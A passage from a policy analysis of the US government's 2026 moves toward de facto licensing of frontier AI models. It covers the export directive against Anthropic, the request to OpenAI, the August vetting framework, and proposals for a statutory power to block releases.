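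Sources briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the sources said, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

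The framework leaves out open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones, so officials may have thought they posed less immediate danger. But review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall their weights.

### Four tests for a licence

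An ordinary licence, such as a permit to run a nuclear reactor, has a basis in law, published criteria, an authority that can refuse it, and a penalty for going ahead without it. The table shows which of these features the administration's actions in 2026 had.

| Test | Export directive on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | August framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Export law, stretched in a new and disputed way | No order compelling OpenAI | Executive order, voluntary by its own terms |
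| Published criteria | None | None | None, and the threshold is classified |
| Power to refuse | Yes, by denying an export licence | None in law, though OpenAI waited | None in the order |
| Penalty | Criminal prosecution | None in law | None in the order |

In the case in the first column, the department threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. A wilful violation of the 2018 act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

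The directive was therefore a real licensing requirement, but it covered only one company's exports and came only after the models were on sale. The request to OpenAI fits the definition of de facto licensing, since OpenAI held back a finished product until officials were satisfied, although no law required it to. The framework by itself passes none of the tests.

Adam Conner, who directs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps should be judged together. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and points out that the public did not know which models it covered or who could read the framework. In a fuller version of the argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center, he reasons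 that OpenAI could not treat the government's request as optional because it had just seen the same government take Anthropic's models off the market. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. His main worry is that a president could secretly favour some companies, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

However, OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate. It had supported voluntary vetting in May, had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the directive, and wanted a say in the rules they were writing. If a company refused a similar request and released its model anyway, the officials' response would be better evidence. The White House's description would be right if they did nothing, and Conner's would be right if they sent another export letter.

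### From improvised approval to law

In September the administration added to these arrangements by reaching an accord with six companies. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is due to complete an audit by 31 December. Neither the accord nor the task force was created by statute, so a later president could abandon both.

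Conner wants Congress to replace improvised approval with a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. On the day it switched off Fable, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

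Conner mentions Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's kill-switch bill and Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, as the second bill is formally called, would establish federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI, according to its text dated 22 July.

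When tests are unreliable, a power to block releases is easier to defend than a licence, because officials have to justify stopping a model but don't have to certify that it is safe. The American drug law of 1938 was similar in that companies could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. Under either system, a danger that officials miss during the review reaches the public. The veto that Senate negotiators discussed in September would work in much the same way. Democrats will have more influence over any such bill when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

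### How much the danger explains

The speed of the change is good evidence that a demonstrated danger affects policy. In July 2025 the administration's plan for AI began with removing red tape, and less than a year later the same administration was deciding which companies could use a new model. Its views on China and its general dislike of regulation had not changed. Mythos led directly to the May order, though the order was mild.

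But the government's restrictions did not match the severity of the danger. It imposed none in April, when Anthropic announced model abilities that alarmed officials. Its harshest measure came in June, in response to a bypass that Anthropic said exposed nothing unusual. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad, because the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to permit every lawful military use of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks after the June measure weaken that suspicion because they applied to a competitor, but the government made a request to OpenAI, whereas it had given Anthropic a legal order.

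In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein had offered a different explanation for harsh measures. They warned that without a settled process for handling a threat, the White House would improvise one under pressure and overreach. The directive came 17 days later. Trump had signed his order by then, but agencies had not yet designed the framework, and Lutnick turned to the export rules. A danger may thus make officials willing to act, while their existing powers determine what they do.

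Actual harm had less effect than this explanation would predict. Companies saw the final framework in early August, after OpenAI had confirmed the Hugging Face break-in, but Axios found that it had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Officials may have had too little time to add one. But they had already collected companies' comments on a draft, and a reporting process would have been a much smaller step than approving customers one by one.

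Britain had good information about the same danger because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. British customers lost access to the model in June along with everyone else. In December ministers still opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. They also saw the American directive as a warning that Washington could cut off a foreign country's access to a model overnight.
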